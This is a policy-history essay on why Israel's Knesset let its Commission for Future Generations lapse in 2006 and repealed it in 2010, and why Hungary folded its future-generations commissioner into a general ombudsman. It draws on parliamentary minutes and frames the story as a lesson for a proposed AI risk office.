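# Why Israel and Hungary ended or weakened their offices for future generations, and what that implies for an AI risk office

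## Two offices created to speak for people not yet born

A future-generations office is a public body whose legal task is to speak for the interests of people not yet born. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations by statute in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. Hungary's parliament created an independent Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in 2007, whom the country replaced in 2012 with a deputy under a general ombudsman. Each office had only one head, Shlomo Shoham in Israel and Sándor Fülöp in Hungary. The reasons for these changes are disputed. They bear on the newer idea of a public office for severe or long-term risks from advanced artificial intelligence, which would also ask living voters to give something up now for benefits that arrive later and that few people may notice.

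### The case for a spokesman

The case for these offices starts from the fact that people not yet born cannot vote, though today's governments decide how much debt they will inherit and where nuclear waste is stored. Politicians also gain little by planning for them. The political philosopher González-Ricoy notes in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* that higher taxes, lower benefits and new regulations hurt a government at once, while the skilled workforce or stable climate they help produce comes much later. He gives the example of Álvaro Nadal, a former head of Spain's budget office, who defended cuts to research on the ground that research does not pay in the short term. He also cites an estimate by Heckman and colleagues that a dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children returns 12.2 dollars in the long run, with later gains discounted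 at 5 per cent a year. A government that skips this spending saves money now, and voters do not remove it from office over the lost returns.

The sponsors of the Israeli law reasoned the same way in the notes they attached to it. They wrote that politicians tend to deal with whatever worries their voters now and hope that the rest will become "the problem of another government or another Knesset". They listed polluted ground and air, damaged pension funds, genetic engineering and the side effects of new technology as things a commissioner might catch. They also cited the Millennium Bug, the fault in computers that stored years as two digits, which they thought foresight might have prevented, though they admitted that it had nothing to do with legislation. Five members of the Knesset tried to bring the office back in 2021 with a bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021*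 (2021), that copied these passages almost word for word but left out the Millennium Bug.

Shoham's favourite example was pensions. In June 2003 he told a subcommittee of the Knesset House Committee that the state had taken 137 billion shekels from later generations through the deficit in the pension funds, because today's children would pay for their parents' retirement (*פרוטוקול מס' 1 מישיבת ועדת המשנה של ועדת הכנסת*, 2003). The figure is an advocate's, but the mechanism is clear. People who run up the debt retire on it, and it is repaid by their children, who were too young to object.

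Elections cannot be the whole explanation, though. González-Ricoy points out that democracies all hold elections but differ widely in how much debt they run up, how much they invest in education and how well they keep their forests. If open government, low corruption or proportional voting already protects future generations to some extent, a special office has to add to that protection to be worthwhile. Putting the present first is not always wrong either, since it may be fair to pass some costs on to later generations if they are likely to be richer.

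An office for future generations also has to decide which interests to defend. In *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for the democracy-support body International IDEA, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) grant that nobody can identify the interests of future people with certainty and that future people will disagree among themselves. They settle on clean air, food, water and a healthy environment, and probably security and self-determination. González-Ricoy similarly argues that the living owe distant generations enough for a decent minimum rather than equality with themselves, partly because a minimum requires much less guesswork about what those people will want.

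That answer works well for a poisoned aquifer but less well for a railway budget, and the Israeli commission dealt with both. Its twelve fields included education, the economy and demography. Shoham told the 2003 subcommittee that almost anything before the Knesset could count as a matter for future generations, and that his main difficulty had always been deciding where to step in.

### What kind of body each was

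An ombudsman is an official, usually elected by parliament, who investigates complaints against public bodies and reports on them. The Hungarian commissioner fitted that description. The Israeli sponsors also called their commissioner an ombudsman, but his statutory tasks, which did not mention complaints, were to comment on bills and regulations, advise members of parliament and write reports.

Most offices for future generations have only soft powers, which let them advise, report, investigate and publish, but others may ignore the result. Hard powers bind or stop others, for instance by suspending a decision or taking it to court. The Israeli and Hungarian offices had more than soft powers. The Israeli commissioner could delay a bill while he prepared an opinion, and the Hungarian commissioner could suspend administrative orders and turn to the Constitutional Court.

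An office is entrenched when the law protects it from being abolished by an ordinary majority vote, usually through a constitutional clause that only a qualified majority can amend. The Israeli commission had no such protection, because it was based on a chapter of an ordinary statute and the chapter included no special rule for its own repeal.

### How each office began

The Israeli office began as a bill brought by individual Knesset members rather than the government. Yosef Lapid led it, and five other members signed it: Victor Brailovsky, Eliezer Sandberg, Yehudit Naot, Avraham Poraz and Yosef Paritzky. The Constitution, Law and Justice Committee took up the bill on 31 July 2000. The attendance list in the committee's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט* (2000), shows that two committee members came, Lapid and the chairman, Amnon Rubinstein. The committee's legal adviser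 was Shlomo Shoham.

The Knesset passed the bill on 19 March 2001 as an amendment to the law on parliament's own workings (Knesset, *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001*, 2001). It placed the commissioner inside parliament, with a five-year term that the Speaker could renew. The Knesset's research centre surveyed about a dozen countries and found no similar office. Its survey, which the Knesset Commission for Future Generations later printed, turned up mostly councils and panels that advised governments. The closest parliamentary body was Finland's Committee for the Future, whose 17 members were all members of parliament.

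Shoham, the legal adviser from the July meeting, became the commissioner and dates his service from 1 January 2002. He met with some cynicism, which he blamed partly on the title "commissioner for future generations". He thought it bombastic and would have preferred "commissioner for sustainable development". By the middle of 2003 he had three half-time specialists to cover the twelve fields.

Johnson and Asquith, who interviewed Fülöp in 2010, report that non-governmental organisations in Hungary had lobbied for years before parliament created the post in 2007. Fülöp took office in 2008 for a six-year term, alongside three existing commissioners for civil rights, minority rights and privacy. His staff handled complaints, commented on draft laws and did research to back their recommendations. Over 14 months they received 600 complaints and 30 legislative drafts.

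Shoham told the Knesset's House Committee in 2010 that Hungary had set up its office based on Israel's experience. He was arguing to save his old post, so the claim deserves some caution. It is still consistent with the story about the lobbying, since campaigners could well have pointed to Israel as a model.

Because of these origins, the two offices began with different constituencies, meaning living, organised people who would notice and protest if an office closed. The Hungarian commissioner had the support of the groups that had campaigned for the post, and anyone who brought a complaint might join them. The Israeli commission had six sponsors and the legislators it served. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a survey in six countries, not including Israel or Hungary, in which public support for institutions of this kind was above 75 per cent, but people who approve of an idea in a survey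 may still do nothing when a parliament drops it.

### When each office began and ended

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2000 | Israel | Committee takes up Lapid's private bill |
| 21 November 2000 | Israel | First reading in the Knesset |
| 19 March 2001 | Israel | Knesset passes the law |
| 1 January 2002 | Israel | Shoham begins work as commissioner |
| 2006, by 30 October | Israel | Shoham leaves office and has no successor |
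| 2007 | Hungary | Parliament creates the commissioner's post |
| 2008 | Hungary | Fülöp takes office |
| 23 November 2010 | Israel | House Committee debates a bill to repeal the 2001 law |
| 2010 | Israel | Repeal, by the account in the 2021 bill |
| End of 2011 | Hungary | The independent post ceases to exist |
| January 2012 | Hungary | A deputy under the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights takes over the subject |

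Secondary sources give different years for the end of each office. Averchenkova and colleagues write that the Israeli office dissolved in 2005 and the Hungarian one in 2011. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) and NCSDs' directory entry *National Commission for Future Generations* give 2006 for Israel, and González-Ricoy gives 2012 for Hungary.

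The Israeli record supports 2006, rather than 2005, as the year the office ended. A commissioner's term ran five years from appointment, and the law passed on 19 March 2001, so no full term could have ended before March 2006. If the office had ended in 2005, Shoham must have resigned or lost the post early, but González-Ricoy and the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development both describe one term and then closure. He had left by 30 October 2006. The Knesset House Committee's minutes for that day, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006), list him among the guests as the former commissioner and include on the agenda a bill by Avigdor Yitzhaki to abolish the post.

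The exact month he left office is less certain. A five-year term starting on 1 January 2002 would have ended at the end of December 2006. His term most likely ran from a formal appointment some months before he started work, since the law had called for the first appointment within six months.

The law that created the office called for a new appointment at least thirty days before the old term ended, "if at all possible", but the Knesset made none. Ending an office by appointing no successor while leaving the law in place is non-renewal. Four years later the post was still vacant. The Knesset House Committee's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010) records a November 2010 meeting at which Moshe Gafni, who had introduced the repeal bill with Yariv Levin, complained that the Knesset was breaking its own law. The sponsors of the 2021 bill date the repeal to 2010. On 23 November the committee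 was still preparing the repeal bill for its first reading, so if they are right, the remaining votes all took place in the last weeks of that year.

The two dates for Hungary describe a single changeover. According to the Hungarian Parliament, separate commissioners served until 2011, and a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with deputies, replaced them in January 2012. One of those deputies took over responsibility for the interests of future generations, and Averchenkova and colleagues include that deputy in their table of existing institutions, so "dissolved" is too strong a word. Hungary did lose the independent post, at least two years before Fülöp's six-year term was due to end.

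### Four explanations

Members of the Knesset complained that the Israeli commission cost too much and interfered in their work. A competing explanation is that the commission ended because its sponsors had lost their influence and no organised voters supported it. The Hungarian government described its change as legal tidying, in which a new constitution merged several ombudsmen, including the commissioner for future generations, into one office. The government's critics say the commissioner had got in its way and that the merger removed a check on its power.

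## The view that Israel's commission interfered too much in parliament

Teschner, who studied such bodies for the Knesset's research centre in 2013, attributed the end of the Israeli commission to members' complaints about cost and interference. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development quotes one member's complaint from Teschner's paper that the commission had not kept facts and a range of positions separate from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". That member thought an outsider had taken over part of the members' job.

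### What the members objected to

Members argued the case at length on 23 November 2010, when the Knesset House Committee prepared the repeal bill. Moshe Gafni, one of its two sponsors, began by listing the people who already oversaw him, to whom the commissioner had been added. The committee's legal adviser told him what was constitutional, the State Comptroller audited his decisions, and anyone sitting at the committee table could challenge a law in the High Court even if members had passed it unanimously. Gafni thought elected members had lost so much standing that democratic government was close to ending. He also disliked the commissioner's Hebrew title, *natziv*, because it recalled the High Commissioners of British rule, and he joked about asking the British prime minister to send one.

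Gafni said he could not remember failing to vote for an environmental law, but that members should think about future generations themselves. Rachel Adatto of the Kadima party, who worked on environmental questions with two of the commission's defenders, also backed repeal. She said that since 2001 the environment ministry had grown strong and green organisations had become regular participants in committees, so members no longer needed a body to make them think ahead.

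Yariv Levin, the bill's other sponsor and the chairman of the meeting, made the most careful argument. He accepted that members needed information about long-term effects, but he wanted elected people to draw the conclusions. For example, he said, researchers could forecast how much land Bedouin settlements in the Negev desert would cover in 2020 if trends continued. One member would welcome the forecast, another would look for a compromise, and Levin would see a danger to the country's existence. He said voters send members to parliament to make that choice, and "if they take that from us, we can go home".

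Nitzan Horowitz, who wanted to keep the office, replied that members were free to ignore its advice. Levin agreed, but said that ignoring it would put him at a disadvantage in public debate. He could argue with Horowitz as an equal but not with "the oracle of Delphi". Unlike a politician's private adviser, a commissioner speaks publicly and with the authority of his post. Avraham Michaeli, another member, compared this to committees of inquiry headed by a judge, where members who disagree with the judge's written opinion look like lesser people. Levin also worried about whom the Knesset might appoint next, perhaps a former judge who wanted the courts to have more power over parliament.

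This objection is serious because it applies even if the commissioner did nothing improper. Modest, well-informed advice can still change who wins an argument, and voters cannot remove the person who gives it.

Members said much less about cost. Michaeli thought having one body instead of two made budgetary sense, but nobody gave the committee a figure. The evidence on staff suggests that the office was small. In 2003 Shoham told a subcommittee of the Knesset House Committee that he wanted to make his three half-time posts full-time and add a secretary and a legal trainee, all within his existing budget. When he first asked for staff, people told him that the country was under siege and had no money, and that he only wanted an office and an official car. He said he had no car. He also said the commission could not have done a hundredth of its work without free research help from outside,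 including from the Technion and Tel Aviv University.

The post was already vacant, so repeal could save only what a future commissioner might cost. Shoham also offered to accept a smaller staff, since the Knesset's research centre had grown and its employees could help a new commissioner.

### What the law allowed

Most of the commissioner's powers came from sections 30 to 35 of the amended Knesset Law. The remaining sections, 36 to 48, covered matters such as appointment, dismissal and budget. The table follows the official Hebrew text that the Knesset passed.

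| Section | What it gave the commissioner | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Twelve subjects: environment, natural resources, science, development, education, health, the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology and law | The Constitution, Law and Justice Committee could add others |
| 31–32 | The task of giving the Knesset data and opinions, commenting on bills and regulations, advising members and writing reports | No duty on anyone to follow his advice |
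| 33 | Independence, with only professional considerations to guide him | None stated |
| 34(a)–(b) | A copy of every bill, and of regulations that came before committees | No regulations on legally confidential matters |
| 34(c)–(e) | An invitation to debates on bills he had flagged, with reasonable time to prepare | The committee's chair judged what was reasonable |
| 34(f) | A summary of his opinion alongside the bill when it reached the full Knesset | None stated |
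| 34(g) | A seat in any debate of any committee | The chair's approval if the debate was secret by law |
| 34(h)–(i) | A committee discussion of his reports and a debate of the full Knesset on his annual report | The committee could choose whether to pass on conclusions |
| 35 | The right to demand information from any body that the State Comptroller audited under the listed categories | A minister could refuse on grounds of security, foreign relations or public safety |

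The commission's list of subjects left little out. Shoham pointed out in 2010 that it did not include foreign affairs or defence, and when Levin asked why law was included, he answered that the commission had never dealt with that subject. Inbal Gavrieli, a member of the 2003 subcommittee, had suggested a narrower rule. She thought the office should concentrate on irreversible damage, which in practice meant the environment. Parliament could correct a mistake over schooling in the next budget. Shoham kept to the wider list, and the law supported him, but this involved him in the work of more members.

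Under section 35, a minister who withheld information for security reasons still had to release whatever part was harmless. The obligation applied to ministries, local authorities and state enterprises. By 2010 the research centre had a similar right to information, and Levin argued that this had made the commissioner unnecessary.

Section 31 required the commissioner to give the Knesset both data and opinions, which weakens the complaint about moral judgement, at least as a complaint against Shoham. When he gave an opinion, he was doing what parliament had asked, so Levin's dispute was with the Knesset of 2001, which had wanted an official who took positions.

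The commissioner's power to delay was narrower than English descriptions suggest. Under the Hebrew law, the committee's chair decided how much time was reasonable and could allow less than the commissioner requested. The unofficial translation in the Knesset Commission for Future Generations' brochure says "at his discretion", which a reader could take to mean the commissioner's discretion. Elsewhere, the brochure doesn't mention discretion and says only that the commissioner must have reasonable warning before a debate.

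### The railway reorganisation

The reorganisation of Israel's railways shows how these provisions worked together. The plan moved the railways out of the Ports and Railways Authority into a separate company, Israel Railways. Under the 2001 law, the Knesset's secretariat had to send Shoham the bill once it was tabled. If he decided it mattered for future generations, he told the Speaker, who told the chair of the committee responsible. The chair then had to invite him and set a date that left him time to prepare.

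Shoham told the 2003 subcommittee about the next stage, the debate in the Economics Committee, where he was concerned about what the new company would own. People were dying from air pollution and road accidents, he said, and within four or five years the roads would be too full to drive on. Governments could not restrict private cars until there was a decent alternative, and the railways could not build one without assets to finance it. After what he called a very hard debate, the railways kept assets worth more than 5 billion shekels.

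Omri Sharon, the subcommittee's chairman, was not fully convinced. He said that much of the railways' money had come from the ports' profits and that the two businesses had different aims. Shoham answered that, according to the figures he had received, the ports had not passed on the share they should have. The dispute was partly about how much a country should spend on trains instead of roads. That is an ordinary political question with long-lasting effects, and Shoham had taken a side.

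If the commissioner gave his opinion before a bill's first reading, a summary went into the bill's explanatory notes. A later opinion went into an appendix to the version that the committee sent for the second and third readings. The brochure's flow chart also shows that the committee could agree on changes with the commissioner, who then did not have to submit an opinion. Shoham did not say which route the railway bill took, and his own account is the only evidence that his intervention decided the outcome.

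### What the commission did in five years

In 2010 Shoham gave the House Committee figures for his whole term. The commission had dealt with 273 matters, including 93 bills (about 19 a year). It had written 145 position papers and opinions and made 73 recommendations on legislation. These figures do not show how often the Knesset changed a law because of the commission's work.

Shoham explained that the commission usually said a bill was right but needed amending. Levin interrupted to say that he could understand being told a bill would have certain consequences, but not that it was "right". Shoham asked not to be held to the word and withdrew it. The exchange was central to their disagreement, because the commission's ordinary work consisted of the kind of judgement Levin did not want from it.

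The 2003 minutes show more of what the commission achieved. Shoham said that a law creating a national council for civilian research and development had passed with his support. He also said that quite a number of proposals in the government's economic programme had changed or disappeared after the commission intervened, though he was not always happy with the outcome. Sharon counted the law on public libraries as a partial success. Shoham had argued against a cut affecting the integration of disabled children into ordinary schools on the grounds that each child it pushed into special education would cost 150,000 shekels a year. He regretted having to argue from cost, but he found that members listened when he told them a measure would cost them more later.

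The commission also had disappointments. Shoham wanted a bill protecting the Mediterranean coast to declare that the beaches belonged to the public, and thought no law would be better than one without this clause. An early attempt had failed, and the government feared compensation claims from people who already had rights on the shore. In August 2004, when his bill on sustainable development had reached a committee of ministers, he told the subcommittee that an advisory body was popular because it could always side with the good people, but that the work was frustrating unless it produced real results with industry and property developers, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3* (2004).

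### Whether the commission had a veto

Later descriptions often make the office sound more powerful than this. According to NCSDs, a directory of sustainable development councils, the advocacy organisation World Future Council holds that the commission had an informal veto over law-making. The commission's brochure may have encouraged this idea by describing an office with "the means to prevent such legislation from taking place".

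The statute did not give the commissioner a veto over votes, and no provision made a law invalid if a committee went ahead without him. Shoham told the 2004 subcommittee that he had only the power to ask for delay in certain situations, and that an unelected official must not have a veto. But he also described his power to intervene in legislation as among the greatest ever given to an unelected person.

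An informal veto would have had to work through the threat of delay. A committee chair who needs to finish a bill before the session ends may accept an amendment rather than wait for an opinion, particularly a critical one that will appear beside the bill. Under the agreement route in the brochure, the commissioner could drop his formal opinion in return for changes. Shoham's own description, which the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development quotes, fits this. He wrote that a commissioner could cause "uncomfortable delays" but risked antagonising everyone, so he invoked the power rarely, implicitly and behind the scenes.

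That is bargaining power, which is much weaker than a veto. The chair could refuse to bargain by setting an early date, and a chair with a secure majority had little reason to fear a critical appendix. When Shoham appeared before the committees in 2003, 2004 and 2010, he did not name any bill that failed because he had asked for time. The government's economic programme is the most likely place to find such a case, since a large package is vulnerable to delay, but he credited the results there to clear positions and good information.

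Levin objected to a commissioner who publicly pressured members, but Shoham says he did much of his work in private. Colleagues who negotiated with him privately may have found this easier to accept, but voters could not tell which changes to a bill came from an unelected official.

### How Shoham answered the charge of interference

Shoham had questioned his own authority. In 2004 he asked the subcommittee who had made him the advocate of its members' children and grandchildren, and who had entitled him to decide what was good for them. Sharon suggested that the office should supervise and keep options open without trying to lead. Shoham thought that supervision also required a view of what he was protecting, but he accepted part of the suggestion, saying that his main task was to leave later generations room to choose. Even if it made sense to build homes on the last empty stretch of Tel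 Aviv's shore, he said, the present generation might not be entitled to use it up. He made the same point about the potash in the Dead Sea.

This answer works best for things that people can use only once. It does not settle how a railway should finance itself or how much a school should spend. Sharon also thought that holding back development might itself leave later generations worse off, and neither he nor Shoham had any way of telling whether development or restraint would hurt them more.

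Fodor (2013), in *Institutional representation of future generations; successes and barriers*, interviewed representatives of the Israeli commission and of similar offices in New Zealand, Hungary and Wales. None of the four had a precise definition of future generations. In practice, they protected the natural systems that living people depend on, so that those people could sustain themselves in the long run. This is closer to the work of an ordinary environmental regulator than to predicting the future, but it also leaves officials much freedom to decide what future people need.

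In 2010 Shoham argued that his office had been part of the Knesset, that it could only recommend, and that in five years none of its interventions had ended up in the High Court. The research centre could not replace it, because the centre was not allowed to give opinions. Horowitz added that the centre worked on request, so a problem no member had noticed might never come up. He also pointed out that governments keep outside advisers even though ministries have their own experts. For example, the prime minister has a National Security Council as well as a defence ministry.

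Shoham's point about the court only partly addresses Gafni's fear. In 2003 Shoham wanted the beach clause partly because it would let the Supreme Court stop further losses of the shore. Knesset members who worried that judges were taking over their work could reasonably see him as an ally of the judges, even though the Knesset itself would have had to pass the clause.

His other defence was less persuasive. He told the House Committee that the attempt to get rid of the office had followed cases in which it supported long-term measures and people with particular interests lost out. Levin replied that this was exactly what he objected to, because Shoham assumed that the commissioner saw everyone's good while his opponents saw only their own. Shoham may have been right about some opponents' motives, but he gave no names or cases at the meeting, and his claim does not address Levin's argument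 about who should decide.

### Whether Israel could afford to think ahead

The people who told Shoham in his early days that the country was under siege were treating long-term thinking as a luxury. Sharon made a milder version of this argument in 2004, saying that societies turn to the environment once they have escaped hunger and established themselves, and that the first Jewish settlers could not have worried about it. He also defended the industrial zone at Ramat Hovav in the south, which polluted its surroundings but brought jobs and exports to the region.

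Shoham did not deny that Israel faced real dangers, but he thought a considerable part of the sense of emergency was habit. When he told a minister that the Netherlands had a five-year budget, the minister offered to settle for five months. As a remedy, Shoham was working with the finance ministry on a rule that would make ministries show a strategic plan, and account for what earlier money had achieved, before asking for more. He also mentioned the Hula, a lake and marsh in northern Israel that an earlier generation had drained, believing it was right to do so. In his view, a strong country was one that could adapt when it found such a mistake.

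Dov Khenin, who defended the office in 2010, rejected the argument that it was a luxury and said Israel needed it more than other countries did. Israel is small and crowded, so planning mistakes do more harm there, and its constant crises push slow problems to the margins of politics. He thought this made it more important to have someone whose job was to raise those problems. This is a good reason to want the work done, but Levin already agreed that members needed to see long-term effects, and he still did not want a commissioner to do it.

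### What a weaker office would have changed

If the commission's legal powers were the real grievance, offering to limit them should have helped. At the 2010 meeting Shoham said he had no objection to repealing the delay provision. He was also willing to change the commissioner's title and to reconsider the duty to invite the commissioner to debates, and he suggested that the next holder could be a professor of ecology instead of a judge. The umbrella group of Israel's environmental organisations and the national students' union jointly proposed further concessions, under which the office would stay out of clearly foreign and defence matters, committee chairs would keep their independence, and each new Knesset could replace the commissioner.

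Levin told them that their proposal was much worse than the existing law. The proposal included a public council that could make requests of the commissioner, which to him meant more outsiders. He offered instead to consider letting the research centre raise subjects on its own initiative, and promised to mention this in the bill's explanatory notes. The committee then approved the repeal bill for its first reading by four votes to one.

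The concessions did not move him because he objected to any public official giving opinions to parliament, even one without a right to delay. Michaeli wanted to preserve the commission's mandate in some form but saw no point in two overlapping bodies. Adatto thought the commission had become superfluous. The four votes for repeal therefore reflected at least two complaints, interference and duplication, and a different design might have avoided the duplication.

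The timing also limits how much the interference argument can explain, because Levin, Gafni and their colleagues were debating an empty post. There had been hostility earlier. Avigdor Yitzhaki introduced an abolition bill in 2006, and Horowitz hinted in 2010 that personal matters might have played a part in the previous attempt. But members who dealt with Shoham while he was in office seem to have paid little attention to the subcommittee that oversaw him. Sharon and Gavrieli were the two who came to its meeting in June 2003. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 2* (2004) lists only Sharon for the meeting that February. In August he was again the only subcommittee member there, though Roni Bar-On, another member of the Knesset, came in towards the end.

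## The view that Israel's commission lost its sponsors and had no voters behind it

Only the chairman regularly attended the subcommittee, which suggests indifference as much as resentment. On this second view, members of the Knesset could close the commission without feeling strongly about it. By late 2006 its sponsors had lost their seats, the people who decided its future owed it nothing, and no organised group of voters was likely to protest.

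### Six sponsors from one small party

All six members who signed the bill belonged to Shinui, a secular, free-market party. They were its entire group in parliament, since it had won six seats in 1999. Shinui was in opposition when the bill passed. Other parties voted for the bill, but no governing party had proposed it or tied its reputation to it.

Shinui grew to fifteen seats in 2003 and joined Ariel Sharon's government, where Lapid became justice minister and Poraz interior minister, but it left the government in December 2004. In January 2006 the party split after its internal elections. Lapid left politics, Poraz led a group of members into a new party called Hetz, and neither Shinui nor Hetz won a seat in the March election. None of the six sponsors sat in the new Knesset, and neither did Omri Sharon or Inbal Gavrieli, the two members who had overseen the commission.

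Kadima, a party only a few months old, was now the largest. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Knesset Highlights*, its senior figures were veterans, mainly from Labor and Likud. Dalia Itzik of Kadima replaced Reuven Rivlin of Likud as Speaker. This change probably mattered more than the sponsors' defeat, because the law left the choice of a new commissioner largely to the Speaker.

### How the office could end without a vote

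The law protected a serving commissioner from dismissal for giving unwelcome opinions. According to the translation that the Knesset Commission for Future Generations printed, the Speaker could remove him only with the House Committee's agreement, after a hearing, and only for unfit conduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction. But his term ended after five years, and appointing another commissioner required several steps.

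| Step | Who had to act | What happened in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a public committee of three Knesset committee chairs and three academics to examine candidates (section 38) | The Speaker | Itzik did not set it up |
| Recommend two or more candidates, with at least four of the six members in favour (sections 38–39) | The public committee | No committee existed |
| Appoint a candidate (section 36) or give the old commissioner another term (section 41) | The Speaker, with House Committee approval for a new candidate | No appointment |
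| Finish between ninety and thirty days before the old term ended, "if at all possible" (section 40) | The Speaker | The period passed |
| Name one of the commission's staff as a substitute, to act while the post was vacant (section 48) | The Speaker | No substitute appears in the 2010 debate |

The Speaker could therefore stop the process by doing nothing. Ruhama Avraham, the House Committee chair, would also have chaired the public committee, but she told members in October 2006 that she could not convene a body the Speaker had not created. The law gave nobody else the power to make the appointment and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

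The law's one safeguard against a vacancy was a substitute, who would have had the commissioner's powers until a successor took office. A Speaker who wanted to silence the commission would therefore have gained little by delaying the appointment. But the substitute had to come from the commission's own staff, and the House Committee decided what staff there would be and on what terms. Itzik said the employees were good people who would move to other jobs in the Knesset. Once they had gone, nobody was eligible to be the substitute. By 2010, as Levin put it, the commissioner existed in law but not in practice.

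The commission's funding was also insecure. It had its own line in the Knesset's budget, so the same members whose bills the commissioner examined decided how much he could spend. The law also barred a former commissioner from party politics for a year after he left, which limited what he could do to save the office.

Avraham dated Shoham's appointment to November 2001, so his five-year term was due to end in November 2006. The law called for a successor to be appointed thirty days before the term ended. Shelly Yachimovich, a Labor member, said that the Knesset should have had a successor by 28 October, while Itzik gave 28 November as the formal date. The two dates agree if Itzik's was the end of the term. The House Committee met on Monday 30 October, just after the deadline.

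### The debate of October 2006

Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, asked the Knesset House Committee that day to waive the 45-day wait before the Knesset could debate his abolition bill. The committee's minutes show that he called for urgency because a commissioner, once appointed, would be protected, making it hard to change anything for five years. Yitzhaki said he accepted the principle behind the office and wanted to abolish the law only so that members could quickly write a better one. Yachimovich replied that she had looked for this goodwill in his bill and found none.

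Because a commissioner was hard to dismiss during a term, opponents had a reason to act between terms. A Speaker might have been more willing to appoint the next commissioner if dismissing one had been easy. Since it was not, leaving the post empty was the safest choice for anyone with doubts.

The main complaints that morning were that the commission cost too much and produced too little. Yitzhaki said he had made little use of its work, either as a member or earlier as head of the prime minister's office. David Azoulay, who chaired the committee responsible for the interior and the environment, had hardly used the commission in ten years in parliament, although he often used the research centre. Itzik, a former environment minister, said she had never received a paper from the commission and could not remember her old party, Labor, receiving one.

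Those statements are hard to reconcile with Shoham's count of 145 position papers and opinions. He may have sent most of them to committees, where other members would not have seen them. Even so, Itzik, as Speaker and a former environment minister, should have been one of the office's natural allies, but thought it useless.

Itzik also telephoned Poraz, one of its founders, before making up her mind, and he allowed her to quote him as saying that the idea was well meant but had been a failure. If she reported him fairly, the office might have been lost even if Shinui had survived. But Shinui's disappearance removed the people with the strongest reason to repair the office.

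The two sides disagreed about the commission's cost. Yitzhaki put it at 5 million shekels in the next year's budget, while Shoham said it was 2.3 million and that the commission had six posts, including his own. When another member asked about the difference, Avraham referred him to the Knesset's officials. Itzik objected most to the salaries and the outside consultants' bills. Shoham pointed out that the law did not require a retired judge and that the next commissioner could earn less, which would have answered much of the complaint about cost.

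Yachimovich agreed that the office needed reform but thought its weakness was the problem. She said members could ignore it because its work was not built into the lawmaking process. She wanted a committee to examine how it functioned before anyone abolished it.

The same meeting had begun with a dispute over a different bill, which would have let eighty members expel a colleague from the Knesset. Dov Khenin argued that members should never waive the waiting period for bills about how the Knesset worked, because these needed public and academic discussion. Itzik persuaded the sponsor of the expulsion bill to withdraw her request so that members could study the bill. Itzik then supported acting quickly on the commission, because a delay would have left the Knesset obliged to appoint someone.

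The meeting's guest list includes no outside organisations. Shoham said that social and environmental groups strongly supported the commission, but only he and his staff were there to represent it, and Avraham asked them to leave before members discussed it. Zehava Galon, a member, objected that company lobbyists stayed in the room when their interests came up. The meeting concerned a procedural request, so organisations may not have known about it in time. Still, Itzik could say that members from left and right had told her the office was unnecessary, and nobody in the room could threaten her with public anger.

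### Four empty years and a repeal

Neither Yitzhaki's bill nor the replacement he had promised became law. Leaving the post empty had the same effect as repeal and did not require a majority.

The Knesset could have reversed this after the 2009 election, when Rivlin replaced Itzik and became Speaker again. He had been Speaker for much of Shoham's term, and the law still required him to appoint a commissioner, but the post remained vacant in November 2010. Itzik had claimed in 2006 that Rivlin would privately agree with her about the salary. If she was right, that would help explain why he didn't appoint anyone.

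Levin and Gafni's repeal bill had one short clause, which voided the whole chapter on the commissioner. Gafni said that all but a few members had backed repeal in the most recent vote. Levin belonged to Likud, which was in government, and Adatto said that Kadima, by then in opposition, also supported the bill. The Knesset House Committee sent the bill to its first reading, and repeal apparently followed before the end of the year, by which time the office had been inactive for almost as long as it had operated.

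Besides the complaints about interference and duplication, Gafni argued for abolishing the commission because the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the commissioner's post empty.

Gafni might also have disliked the commission because it came from Shinui, which had built its appeal on opposing ultra-Orthodox parties like his. He had voted against the law in 2001. But nobody mentioned Shinui in the 2010 debate, and the support from Kadima suggests that old quarrels with Shinui were at most a small part of the reason.

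By this time the office did have organised defenders. The umbrella group of environmental organisations had joined the students' union and dozens of other civic groups in a campaign. Naor Yerushalmi, who spoke for the umbrella group, said that every other interest had lobbyists but future generations had none. Noam Witzner, the director of the students' union, said his members had discovered the commission while working on housing, transport and help for young parents. They had wanted to revive it and were surprised to find a bill to abolish it.

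The campaigners were the kind of constituency the commission had lacked, but they came four years too late. Defending a working office is easier than reviving a vacant one, because it has staff, current cases and people who would lose something if it closed. Their defeat by four votes to one therefore shows little about what the same campaign might have achieved in 2006.

### Attempts to bring it back

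In 2021, Gaby Lasky, Mossi Raz, Alon Tal, Gilad Kariv and Ze'ev Binyamin Begin put a revival bill to the Knesset. They came from four parties in the governing coalition, a wider base than the original six sponsors had. None of the five belonged to the coalition's largest party, which was headed by Yair Lapid, whose father had led the first bill.

Naama Lazimi, a Labor member of the Knesset then in opposition, proposed a different design two years later. Her bill, *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים* (2023), would create a council for future generations whose head could describe the range of possible consequences of a decision but could not take a position for or against it. This is close to what Levin wanted in 2010, when he asked for forecasts but objected to advice. Levin was justice minister by 2023, but the bill is a poor test of whether he would now accept such an office, because few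 private bills from opposition members pass, whatever their content. In 2026, Averchenkova and colleagues still counted the Israeli office among those that have closed.

### Who opposed the office, and when

If interference was the main cause, the commissioner's strongest opponents should have been members who had felt his pressure, and they should have complained about it while he was in office. If the cause was a lack of supporters, members should have shown more indifference than anger, and politicians should have ended the commission when doing so was politically easiest.

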